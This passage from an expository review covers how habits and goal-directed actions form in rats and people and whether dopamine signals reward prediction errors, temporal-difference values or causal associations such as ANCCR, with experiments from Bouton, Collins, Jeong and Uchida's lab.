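This change depends on more than the amount of practice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes experiments from Bouton's laboratory in which pressing produced food only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the food had become repellent. Rats that press freely for long periods can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But in the tone experiment, half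 the tones passed without any food. Bouton's group then compared rats that got food in every tone with rats that got it in only half, keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal. Only the rats that could expect food in every tone formed a habit.

Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. However, when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, animals formed habits even when food was uncertain. He thinks the lever may be a more noticeable signal. If he is right about attention, an animal that has learned a reliable regularity about reward stops taking the reward into account when it acts.

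Damage to certain parts of a rat's brain can remove one kind of pressing and leave the other. Rats with damage to the inner part of the upper striatum, or to a frontal area called the prelimbic cortex, ignore devaluation even after moderate training. Rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum, or to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex, still respond to devaluation after training that would give other rats a habit. Goal-directed knowledge therefore survives long practice. Bouton reaches the same conclusion from intact rats, whose habitual pressing becomes goal-directed again if the experimenter moves the rats to a different box or gives them unexpected food.

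Habits have been hard to produce this way in people. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* that only one study had created them by overtraining, and that two attempts with larger samples failed to replicate it. People who hear that a snack has lost its value may stop because they notice that the experimenter wants them to, and a few days of practice may be too little to form a habit.

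### Giving the reward away free

To test whether an animal also believes that its action brings about the outcome, experimenters leave the reward as valuable as before but make the action pointless, a procedure called contingency degradation. One measure of how much an action matters is

ΔP = p(food | press) − p(food | no press)

Suppose a rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. The experimenter then also delivers food in 5% of the seconds in which the rat does not press, so ΔP falls to 0. Food still follows a press as often as before, so on the simplest reading of the law of effect the rat should keep pressing. In 1980, L. J. Hammond found that rats working for water press much less when water is equally likely without a press.

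The free reward might reduce lever pressing only by distracting the rat, which can't press the lever while it is at the spout. Later experimenters taught rats two actions that earned different foods, then also gave them one of the foods for free. The rats reduced the action that earned the free food more than the other action. Extended training can make animals insensitive to this procedure too.

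Degradation is a weaker test of knowledge than devaluation. The rat keeps receiving food while the experimenter changes how food delivery depends on pressing the lever, so a learner with stored values can adjust them from experience. Such a learner could come to treat pressing as no better than waiting without representing which food it was working for.

The relation between pressing and reward may also help determine which actions become habits. A rat that presses faster gets more food if food arrives after a set number of presses, but gains little if food becomes available only after a delay. Habits form sooner under delays, which suggests that they take over when an animal's efforts make little visible difference. But Bouton points out that researchers have rarely tested this explanation for habits that come from practice. His tone experiments fit it poorly, because some rats formed habits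 even though they pressed and ate almost entirely during the tones, which kept pressing and reward closely related.

### A craving the rat has never had

In a devaluation experiment, the rat tastes the food and then falls ill, so it learns the food's new value from experience. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported an experiment in which rats had no chance to do this. One lever slid into the box before a tube squirted an intensely salty solution into the rat's mouth. Another lever came before a squirt of sugar solution. Both squirts came regardless of what the rat did. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever.

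The experimenters next gave the rats drugs that depleted their sodium and tested them with the levers but without any salt. The rats now approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever, even though they had never tasted salt when they needed it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that laboratory food contains so much salt that the animals almost never run short, so experimenters can be confident that the craving is new. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites earlier evidence that rats work for salt the first time they lack it.

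A stored value can't explain why the rats approached the salt lever. By the end of training, the lever had a negative value, say −1, and nothing had updated it, because the rats had not tasted salt since their need began. If bodily need amplified stored values, the lever's value would still be negative, because −1 multiplied by any positive number is negative. A learner might keep separate values for every state of the body, but it would have no value stored for this lever when short of sodium, so the rat would have no reason to prefer it to an unfamiliar one.

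A learned regularity can better explain the rat's behavior if it is combined with the state of the body. The rat had learned that the lever comes before a particular taste, not just something bad. When its body needs sodium, the thought of that taste becomes attractive, and so does the lever that brings it to mind. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that bodily state changes how attractive a learned cue is, much as it changes how pleasant food is.

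Even the planner described earlier would have rated salt as bad if it had learned salt's value only by tasting it. Nothing in the rat's past could have taught it that salt would be good when it lacked sodium. Rats most likely evolved circuits that make salt appealing when their sodium is low. The rat learned that the lever was connected with salt, but the reversal in salt's value came from its body. This fits Byrnes's division between a learned model of the world and innate circuits that steer it.

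The rats' approach was not fully goal-directed, however, because nibbling the lever had never produced salt. For an action that did produce a reward, Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had already eaten that food while full and learned that it was less worth having then. A bodily need may therefore immediately change how attractive a cue is, but affect a learned action only after the animal has tried the outcome in that state.

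### Habits from repetition alone

Many researchers have treated habits as the work of stored values. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* presents this standard view, in which the habit system follows the law of effect by keeping a running average of the reward that each action brought. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose instead that a habit grows whenever an animal repeats an action in a situation, whether or not the action pays. In its simplest form, the strength H of a habit changes like this:

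H ← H + α(c − H)

where c is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it took another. No reward appears in the rule. A separate goal-directed system, which does use reward, picks the good actions, and the habit system copies whatever the animal keeps doing.

In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate an animal choosing between two actions. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is better, but the habit system continues to favour A until the animal has chosen B many times. The model also reproduces the overtrained rats' indifference to devaluation, because a habit in this model holds no information about the food. Miller and colleagues also argue from evidence that brain activity fitting model-free values and activity fitting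 planning occur largely in the same regions, and that damage to those regions mostly disrupts goal-directed behaviour, not habits.

A model built to reproduce known results should also be tested on new data. Nebe and colleagues published their hypotheses before collecting their data. In one task, they varied how often people chose an item separately from how much it paid. In another, they told people which items to choose and paid nothing for the choices. People later showed stronger habits for the items they had chosen more often. But this measure had little relation to older laboratory measures of habit, such as insensitivity to devaluation, and none of the measures was related to the habits people reported in daily life. Repetition clearly affects later behavior, but it isn't certain that this effect is what people ordinarily mean by a habit.

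*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also reports a tendency to repeat earlier choices that doesn't depend directly on past rewards. By contrast, *Exploratory study of the impact of perceived reward on habit formation* followed people trying to take vitamin C regularly, and found that each repetition built the habit faster in those who found taking it pleasant or satisfying in itself. Believing that the vitamin was useful made no such difference. If reward can increase the effect of each repetition, then repetition alone doesn't explain how habits form, at least for self-reported habits.

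### Working memory in place of stored values

Anne Collins has applied this argument to tasks that researchers regard as textbook cases of reward learning. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analysed seven data sets from 594 people. In the basic task, a person sees pictures one at a time and has to find out which of three keys goes with each. The feedback is "correct" or +1 for a right press, and "incorrect" or 0 for a wrong one. A block contains two to six pictures, and each appears 10 to 15 times. As in the data from Eckstein and colleagues, people can rely on working memory when there are only a few pictures, and they rely more on a slower kind of learning as the number grows.

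Each picture has two wrong keys, so Collins looked at which one people pressed when they made a mistake. If someone wrongly presses the left key for a triangle, and a negative prediction error lowers the value of that key, their next mistake should more often be the other wrong key. With few pictures, people did avoid their earlier mistakes. In four of the five datasets that included six pictures, mistakes with six pictures no longer depended on which wrong key people had tried before. In two datasets, people late in a block tended to repeat whichever wrong key they had pressed more often.

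Collins compared many combinations of working memory with a slow learning process. Standard reward learning predicted that people would go on avoiding old mistakes even with six pictures. Making the slow process ignore mistakes didn't solve the problem, because working memory still steered people away from some of them. Another version of the slow process treated wrong and correct presses exactly alike, strengthening the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, much as in the repetition model of Miller and colleagues. Combined with working memory, this version fitted best in all six datasets from the basic task, on a measure that penalised extra adjustable parts.

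The slow process would be useless without working memory, because it would repeat errors as readily as successes. Someone who remembers for a few seconds that the left key was wrong will try another, so correct presses gradually become more common and their links grow stronger. In Collins's simulations, the combined learner made choices much like those of a learner with stored values. The two are hard to tell apart in a task with only two options, because avoiding the wrong option means choosing the right one. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises the talk in which Collins presented this case to other researchers.

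Perfectly reliable feedback might let people rely on memory and switch off a process they would otherwise use, so Collins also analysed a version in which the correct key brought positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. The model combining memory and habit again fitted the 34 participants best. She accepts that other forms of reward learning might explain the mistakes. A model with all three processes also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, although it fitted worse overall, so stored values may be present but contribute little in this task.

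Results from other methods partly support her view. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) concludes that models need flexible memories of past events, not just a few running predictions of reward. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, people chose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points. A computer search for programs that predicted their choices produced a rule in which the latest reward replaces the chosen option's old value, but the values of the other options change gradually. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* still treats the slow process in Collins's task as reward learning.

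In Collins's account, people still use reward, but they do so quickly and deliberately, by remembering which key was right. Reward does not gradually strengthen actions, as Thorndike proposed. The slow process that replaces this strengthening is close to regularity extraction, because it registers which action usually accompanies each picture. But people produce this regularity by acting, and it is useful only because they are trying to be correct.

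### Goals and what people learn

Experimenters usually choose the goal for their subjects, then analyse how the subjects learn to reach it. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue that this hides much of how goals affect learning, because the states, actions and rewards that modellers take as given all depend on what the learner is trying to achieve.

The brain's representation of a state depends on the task. In one study the review describes, monkeys watched the same moving coloured dots and had to judge either their motion or their colour. Activity in the prefrontal cortex differed between the two judgements. In another, people in a scanner imagined using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire, and the patterns in several cortical areas reflected how useful an object was for the current purpose. What counts as an action also varies with the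 task. People learn differently when the correct response is "the leftmost key" than when it is "the key with the blue label", even though both involve pressing a key. The effect of reward also depends on the task. People pick out valuable items quickly when asked for the best one but slowly when asked for the worst.

These examples show that goals affect learning and choice in people and animals that already know a lot. Many of the effects could come from attention selecting among regularities that are already available. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) went further and asked whether a goal can turn a meaningless picture into a reward.

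Their participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, and each picture appeared 12 times in a block. In some blocks, a correct press produced "+1" and a wrong press produced "+0". In the others, two abstract images labeled "Goal" and "Nongoal" appeared before each picture. A correct press produced the goal image, and a wrong press produced the nongoal image. After each result, participants had to press a separate key to collect the outcome if it was good, and not press it if the outcome was bad. This showed whether they still knew which image was the goal.

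In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 54 people and used one to four pairs of images per block. People learned from the images, though these had never been paired with money or food. They learned less well from images than from points, even with one pair, and did worse as the number of pairs rose. Yet they collected goal images as accurately as points, and equally well with one pair or four, so they had not forgotten the current goal. Molinaro and Collins suggest that keeping track of several goals used up memory that people needed for learning the keys, but the images might also have interfered with one another.

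The second experiment kept the number of goal images constant to separate these explanations. Each block used eight figures that combined two shapes, two colours and two fills, and half of them were goals. In easy blocks, a single feature, such as being filled, identified every goal. In hard blocks, people had to consider all three features. The 51 participants learned the keys better in the easy blocks, although each goal image appeared equally often in both, so interference from repeated images alone can't explain the difference. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a set of goals into a simple rule, which they can apply with little effort.

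Participants also made more mistakes in collecting the goals in the hard blocks, so some of them may have learned less because they misread the results. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects, but with 51 people they could have missed a modest one. It is also unclear whether the images became rewarding at all, because people could use a goal image as a sign that they had pressed the right key without enjoying or wanting it. Molinaro and Collins describe the process as reinforcement learning but don't specify its algorithm, and in a very similar task Collins found that memory and habit explained the choices better. The experiment does show that an instruction can determine which outcome people learn to produce.

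### Where goals come from

A regularity account can explain how an animal comes to pursue intermediate goals. If opening a door usually leads to food, a hungry animal has a reason to want the door open. It can learn this link from experience or infer it from separate pieces of knowledge. Molinaro and Collins describe both routes and a social one, in which people see what others pursue and adopt the same goals. Inferring from someone's daily activities that they want to become a doctor also involves recognising patterns in behaviour.

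Each explanation relies on something the learner already values. The door has value because food does, and copying others requires some reason to want what they want. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their proposal is circular, because people choose goals according to their value, and goals help determine what has value. They suggest the circularity may be real and could help explain habits and addiction. But it can only maintain or strengthen a preference that already exists.

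Theories that put goals first still assume a source of value or a model of the world. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* proposes that people always have at least one goal active and find it unpleasant to be without one. In that theory, a goal includes an outcome that already matters emotionally, so something else must give the outcome its value. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* defines a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience. To someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there are equivalent, but they become different once the person also wants coffee on the way. This explains how a goal could determine which differences an animal represents. It doesn't show that goals come before regularities, because the theory assumes that the learner already has a model of its surroundings and doesn't explain how the learner got it.

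For salt, the innate response to a sodium shortage supplies the missing value, and the animal learns how to get the salt. A similar innate response is harder to find for people who spend an evening on a Sudoku or run a race for no prize. Molinaro and Collins doubt that evolution could have provided a separate reward for each of the many things people pursue. A few general rewards, such as approval or the pleasure of getting better at something, might be enough to explain these pursuits. For example, a person who tries to produce an abstract image because an experimenter called it the goal may have learned over many years that following instructions earns approval. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much someone values approval or improvement and use that to predict which new goals they will adopt.

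## What dopamine signals

If the brain uses temporal-difference learning, some signal in it should represent the reward prediction error. As an animal learns, that signal should move from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in this way.

The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes the experiment, in which a flash of light came before a bit of apple or juice. At first, the neurons did not respond to the light but fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light instead, and if no juice followed, their firing dropped below its usual rate. The TD error reproduces each result. If the juice is worth 1, unexpected juice gives an error of 1. Once the monkey has learned, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the error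 of 1 occurs at the light. Juice that arrives as expected then gives an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 − 1 = −1.

In those experiments, 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons showed the pattern, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*.

A neuron that learned to fire at anything paired with reward would also respond to the light. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes two stricter tests. In the first, experimenters add a new cue to one that already predicts juice, which blocks learning about the new cue. When the new cue later appears alone, leaving out the juice causes no dip in firing, and giving it causes a burst. The neurons respond as if the cue predicted nothing, although juice had often followed it. In the second test, animals learn that a cue means an otherwise expected reward will not arrive. Leaving out the reward after this cue also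 causes no dip, and giving it causes a strong burst.

Researchers on both sides of the dispute accept these observations, and independent teams have repeated the 1997 findings in rodents. The two sides disagree about whether the TD error is the right explanation and whether dopamine also signals errors unrelated to reward.

### Adding an error by hand

Recordings can't show that the bursts cause learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether they do by producing bursts when the neurons would normally stay quiet. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can make them fire.

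Their rats first learned that they could get sucrose by entering a port while a sound was on. The researchers then added a visual cue to the sound and gave the same sucrose, an arrangement that normally produces blocking. One group also received one second of stimulation to their dopamine neurons with each delivery of sucrose. A control group received the same stimulation between trials, and another received the laser light but lacked the protein that makes the neurons respond to it.

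The artificial burst unblocked learning. When the visual cue later appeared alone, the rats that had received stimulation with the sucrose spent more time in the port on the first test trial than either control group. The effect was short-lived, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Pairing the stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours didn't change the rats' preference, which suggests that the stimulation hadn't made the sucrose more attractive.

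In a second experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sucrose with plain water. Control rats soon responded less to the sound, but rats that received stimulation with the water largely kept responding. The next day, without stimulation, these rats still entered the port sooner than the controls but no longer spent more time there.

These experiments are good evidence that a brief burst of dopamine activity can cause learning about a preceding cue. They don't show whether the rat came to value the visual cue, as TD learning requires, or learned that sucrose follows it, because the rat would go to the port in both cases.

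### More than an average

In ordinary TD learning, a cue's value is a single number, the average future reward. A cue followed by one unit of juice half the time has the same value as a cue always followed by half a unit. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the brain instead learns how likely each possible reward is.

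It could do so if different neurons gave different weight to good and bad surprises. Suppose each neuron has its own expectation V, which it updates by

V ← V + α⁺δ when δ is positive, and V ← V + α⁻δ when δ is negative

The expectation settles where the upward and downward steps balance. If the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, that point is V = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻). A neuron with equal rates has an expectation that settles at the average, 0.5. If the upward rate is three times the downward rate, the expectation settles at 0.75, and with the opposite bias it settles at 0.25. Together, the neurons carry information about the spread of rewards, which an average leaves out.

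Dabney and colleagues tested the idea by recording from single neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons, in mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. The neurons switched from a dip in firing to a burst at different reward sizes, whereas they should all have switched at the same size if they shared one expectation. The neurons that needed a larger reward to fire a burst also tended to give more weight to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar relation in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, where neurons also learned at different rates from good and bad surprises.

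On this account, the brain's reward system learns how often rewards of each size occur. That is a statistical regularity, so it brings reward learning somewhat closer to regularity extraction, but it concerns only amounts. A rat could know the exact odds of getting one drop or five without knowing whether the drops will be water or milk.

### Looking back from a reward

The early recordings came from highly trained animals in simple tasks. In 2019, Ben Engelhard and colleagues, including Nathaniel Daw, reported that many dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze responded to visual cues, movement or other parts of the task. Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected the standard reward prediction error account to fit. He and his colleagues later proposed that each neuron computes such an error, but from only part of the information the animal has.

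Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued for replacing the account instead of repairing it. In TD learning, a cue prompts a prediction about what will follow. In their alternative, an animal that receives something important looks back for whatever caused it. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. The animal keeps a fading memory of recent events. When a reward arrives, it compares how strongly a cue is present in that memory with how strongly it is present on average. A cue that precedes reward more than chance would predict is a candidate cause.
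2. The animal converts this backward association into a forward one, the chance that reward follows the cue, using Bayes' rule.
3. It combines both into a net contingency. If the result passes a threshold, the animal adds "the cue causes the reward" to a map of causes. It learns the delay between them separately.
4. It adjusts the net contingency for other causes that might explain the same event. The result is the adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR, pronounced "anchor". Dopamine release signals this quantity, which marks an event as worth explaining.

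A cue that has come to predict reward is itself worth explaining, so the animal then looks for what comes before the cue.

The backward and forward associations can differ widely. Suppose a sound occurs ten times in an hour and a drop of water follows each time, but ten more drops arrive without the sound. The forward association is 100%, because water follows every sound, while the backward association is 50%, because a sound precedes only half of the drops. To get the forward figure from the backward one, the animal multiplies 0.5 by the number of drops, 20, and divides by the number of sounds, 10, which gives 1, or 100%.

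In simulations, ANCCR reproduced blocking and the other classic results that researchers had taken as support for the TD error. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two accounts predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, a region in the lower striatum where earlier evidence for the reward prediction error was strongest.

In the first test, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sucrose at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The first drops are the least expected, so the TD error should be largest at first and then shrink slightly as the mice learn to expect sucrose in that setting. ANCCR, by contrast, starts low because the mice have no record of how often sucrose comes, and it rises with experience. The dopamine response rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so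 gradually learning that sucrose is pleasant can't easily explain the rise.

Several other tests used a sound followed three seconds later by sucrose, or variations on that arrangement.

| Test | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Dopamine release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sucrose after a longer wait than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger response |
| First learning that sucrose follows the sound | Response to the sound grows in step with anticipatory licking | Response grows well before licking | Grew well before licking |
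| Delay lengthened from 3 to 9 seconds | Smaller response to the sound, and a dip at 3 seconds | Little change, and no dip | No significant change, and no dip |
| Sucrose stopped altogether | Response to the sound disappears with the licking | Response outlasts the licking | Outlasted the licking |
| Unannounced sucrose added between sounds | No change, if the model covers only the time from sound to sucrose | Rapid fall | Fell faster than when sucrose stopped |
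| A second cue before the first cue's sucrose has arrived | Dip at the second cue | Reduced but positive response | Reduced but positive response |
| Two cues in sequence before sucrose | Response to the later cue grows first | Both grow together at first | Both grew together at first |

In the last test, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second of two cues until the reward. Their TD model predicted that the mice would not learn the task and that the first cue would come to produce a dip in dopamine. Every mouse learned, and the first cue came to produce a positive dopamine response, as ANCCR predicted.

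This seriously challenges the TD models that Jeong and colleagues tested, but there are others. A TD learner attaches values to states, and the researcher has to decide what counts as a state. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every choice. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine responses gradually shift earlier during learning, as TD models predict, but Jeong and colleagues saw no such shift.

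Joe Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests and could explain most of the data with reward-prediction-error models. He concluded that the original experiments might refute one such model but not the whole class. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work on ANCCR, called this a fair point but said it is a problem if no single TD model can explain all the results. A researcher who chooses new states for each experiment is using a different algorithm each time. That flexibility also made general claims about reward maximisation hard to test.

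If ANCCR is right, a burst of dopamine prompts the animal to learn which event regularly came before another, rather than directly adding value to a cue. The animal would therefore be learning a regularity. Reward would still have a special role, because it would determine which events the animal tries to explain first.

### Extra water with and without a warning

A TD model's prediction for the test in which unannounced sucrose arrived between sounds depends on how the model represents the time between trials. If it has no states for that time, extra rewards can't change the value of waiting. But adding states creates another problem. *Learning to Express Reward Prediction Error-like Dopaminergic Activity Requires Plastic Representations* explains that many TD models give every cue its own chain of time-keeping states before the animal knows which cue will matter. Namboodiri considers such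 constant timekeeping impossible for an animal.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with two odours. Odour A came on 40% of trials, and water followed it on 75% of those trials. Odour B came on 20% of trials, and water never followed it. On the other 40%, nothing happened. After five sessions, one group of mice continued as before. For a second group, the researchers replaced the empty trials with trials on which water usually came without warning. A third group received the same extra water, but after a new odour, C.

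Comparing groups two and three provides the test. In both, the chance of water on trials without odour A rose from 0 to 0.5, so ΔP, the difference that odour A makes to the chance of water, fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The share of rewards that followed odour A was also the same in both groups, at one half. An account based on either measure therefore predicts that the mice will respond to odour A in much the same way whether or not a cue signals the extra water.

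Mice that received extra water without warning licked less after odour A, while mice that received it after odour C licked as much as before. Fullness can't explain this difference because both groups received the same extra water. The researchers also recorded dopamine activity in eight mice from the first group and five from the second. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the first group and less, though still significantly, in the second. The paper's abstract reports no change in the second group, but the detailed results support that only for licking.

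TD learning explains the pattern because its error at odour A is the value just after the odour minus the value just before it. If water can arrive at any moment, waiting is already quite valuable, so odour A is less of an improvement. If the extra water comes only after odour C, waiting gains less value, because the mouse still has to smell odour C and wait for the water, and later rewards count for less.

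Only some TD models make this prediction. A model without states between trials predicts no change in either group, and one in which the mouse times the gap perfectly predicts a similar fall in both. A model with a single unchanging state for the whole gap predicts the right order of results, but only if the mouse discounts delayed rewards more steeply than other studies have found. The best model had two states between trials, one for the period soon after a trial and one for when the next trial may begin. The mouse can't observe the switch between them, so its belief that a trial is imminent grows as it waits. Licking in the unannounced-water group supported this model, since the mice stopped licking after odour B and gradually started again.

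Qian and colleagues had designed those two states themselves. To test whether a learner could develop similar states, they trained small artificial neural networks that received only the sequence of odours and water and learned from the TD error. The networks reproduced the pattern of dopamine responses, and their activity came to resemble the beliefs in the two-state model. The researchers also tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced the difference between the groups.

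This experiment counts strongly against ANCCR in its published form, because changing the model's settings doesn't alter its first step, in which the two groups look nearly the same. The experiment doesn't explain some of Jeong and colleagues' results, such as the growing response to random sucrose or the learning that occurred while the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons. The two-state model could be tested further by delivering the water sooner after odour C, which it predicts would make the response to odour A fall more.

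The states matter as much as the error in the wider dispute. A mouse that knows when a new trial is likely has learned a regularity in time, and TD learning then attaches value to it. Qian and colleagues therefore say their model is neither purely model-free nor purely model-based. But their networks learned these states from reward prediction errors, so the experiment doesn't show that mice learn them from exposure alone.

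### A circuit that computes the difference

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) examined how brain tissue could compute a TD error. The preprint comes from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which also ran the experiment with odours A, B and C. Because a natural reward affects much of the brain, the researchers replaced it with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens. They adjusted the stimulation to produce about as much dopamine as a drop of water does.

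One odour came before stimulation on 75% of trials, and another never did. Over days of training, the first odour began to evoke dopamine release, and release dipped when stimulation did not follow. Dopamine neurons also responded less to stimulation that the odour had predicted. The learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, so other processes may contribute much of the signal in ordinary learning.

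The main change was in D1 neurons, one of the two principal cell types in the striatum. They responded more strongly to the odour that came before stimulation, but not to the stimulation itself, so their activity resembled a prediction of value rather than a response to reward.

The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. If the circuit computes a temporal difference, dopamine neurons should respond mainly to changes in D1 activity. The dopamine neurons fired a burst when a steady train of pulses began, and their firing dipped when it ended. When stimulation rose slowly and stopped suddenly, the initial response was weak and the dip was large.

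A TD error also differs slightly from a pure measure of change. In continuous time, with no reward arriving, it is

δ = dV/dt + V ln γ

where dV/dt is the rate at which value changes and γ is the discount factor. During steady stimulation, value doesn't change, so the first term is 0. The second is negative whenever γ is below 1. With the value of γ that Campbell and colleagues estimated, 0.53 per second, the error is about −0.63V. Dopamine activity did settle below its usual level during steady stimulation, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. Their estimate of γ was close to the 0.56 that one earlier study had found in dopamine neurons, although another had found about 0.9.

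To test whether the circuit matters with natural rewards, the researchers used a drug to silence the lateral nucleus accumbens while mice worked in an odour-and-water task. Dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour and much more to expected water, but their response to unexpected water did not change. This is what one would expect if the region supplies the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract.

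In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Namboodiri said the findings do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, because ANCCR also involves a difference in value between the current and previous states. He accepted that the study identifies part of the circuit that computes the difference. Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, said the case would be stronger if the artificial stimulation changed the mice's choices as well as their facial movements.

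The experiment shows that this circuit can compute a TD-like error before the animal has learned a task. But D1 neurons may not always represent expected reward, since the same wiring could compute changes in other quantities they represent. The circuit also doesn't need to represent a goal, even if its learning objective is to predict reward better. Daw told Mesa that researchers still don't know how the brain determines a reward's value.

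### Surprises without a change in value

Researchers can separate errors about events from errors about value by replacing a reward with another of equal value. In 2017, Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and others did this with rats that liked chocolate and vanilla milk equally. Dopamine neurons fired more when the flavour changed unexpectedly, even though the amount stayed the same, so an error based only on value would have been zero.

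The value account could explain learning about a surprising flavour by treating its novelty as briefly rewarding, but that explanation is harder to apply to learning between neutral cues. Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) studied such learning in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, using sensory preconditioning with food instead of the shock in Brogden's version.

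Their main experiment combined this procedure with blocking. Rats learned that cue A preceded cue X, then received A together with a new cue, C, before X. Normally, this blocked learning about C. For some rats, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as X began. The rats then learned that X predicted food, and in the final test they heard C alone. Rats that had received the stimulation looked for food more often, although no food had been present when they learned that C preceded X. In a separate experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons while rats experienced neutral cues together weakened this kind of learning.

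These rats showed blocking with neutral cues, whereas Nazlı and colleagues found no ordinary blocking when people saw neutral pictures. At least in rats, then, a prediction error can affect learning when there is no reward to predict.

Dopamine stimulation can itself be rewarding, so Sharpe and colleagues might still have made C valuable. They addressed this in 2020 in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. They stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned relationships that did and did not involve reward. In all three experiments, the earlier cues became associated with whatever came next, without gaining value of their own. If the same happened in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment, the rats went to the port because the visual cue made them expect sucrose, not because the cue had become valuable.

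Other evidence supports a direct effect of dopamine on value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which animals press levers for dopamine stimulation. Monkeys also came to prefer a picture followed by juice and stimulation to one followed by juice alone. Sharpe and colleagues object that many stimulation studies do not test learning in situations where a natural prediction error would occur. Stimulation may reward an action in one task and help an animal learn a sequence in another.

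In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025), Kahnt and Schoenbaum argue that researchers have tested how well dopamine fits a value error far more often than they have tested whether it also helps animals learn things that don't affect value. Since most experiments change only the amount or probability of reward, a neuron that signaled several kinds of error would usually appear to signal only value errors.

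If dopamine does contribute to learning about neutral events, the brain needs a way to identify which event was surprising. A single burst can't indicate whether the unexpected thing was vanilla milk or a sound. Matthew Gardner, Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed in 2018 that the pattern across many dopamine neurons may carry separate errors for different features, as a learner with the successor representation would need. Alternatively, dopamine may only increase learning, while neurons in the cortex and hippocampus determine what is learned. Researchers could help decide between these possibilities by recording from dopamine neurons to see whether different surprises of equal value produce reliably different patterns of activity.

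Either way, evidence that learning depends on dopamine would no longer be enough to classify it as reward learning. A shared signal for neutral events and rewards supports the strong regularity thesis, because we would expect one if a single process handled both. It doesn't establish the thesis, because the same chemical could contribute to different changes at different synapses.

### Errors about the animal's own actions

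Dopamine can also reinforce a movement without signaling whether that movement was rewarded. In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues studied mice that had to choose between two ports depending on whether they heard mostly high or mostly low tones. Dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, accompanied the choice movement but did not track the value of the outcome. The activity weakened as the mice learned to make that movement after a particular sound.

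The researchers call this signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action the animal took and the action it was expected to take. The term in brackets in Miller and colleagues' habit rule, H ← H + α(c − H), is such an error. If a mouse goes left after low tones and the habit strength for that choice is 0.5, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whether or not the mouse receives water. When the strength has risen to 0.9, the same movement produces an error of only 0.1.

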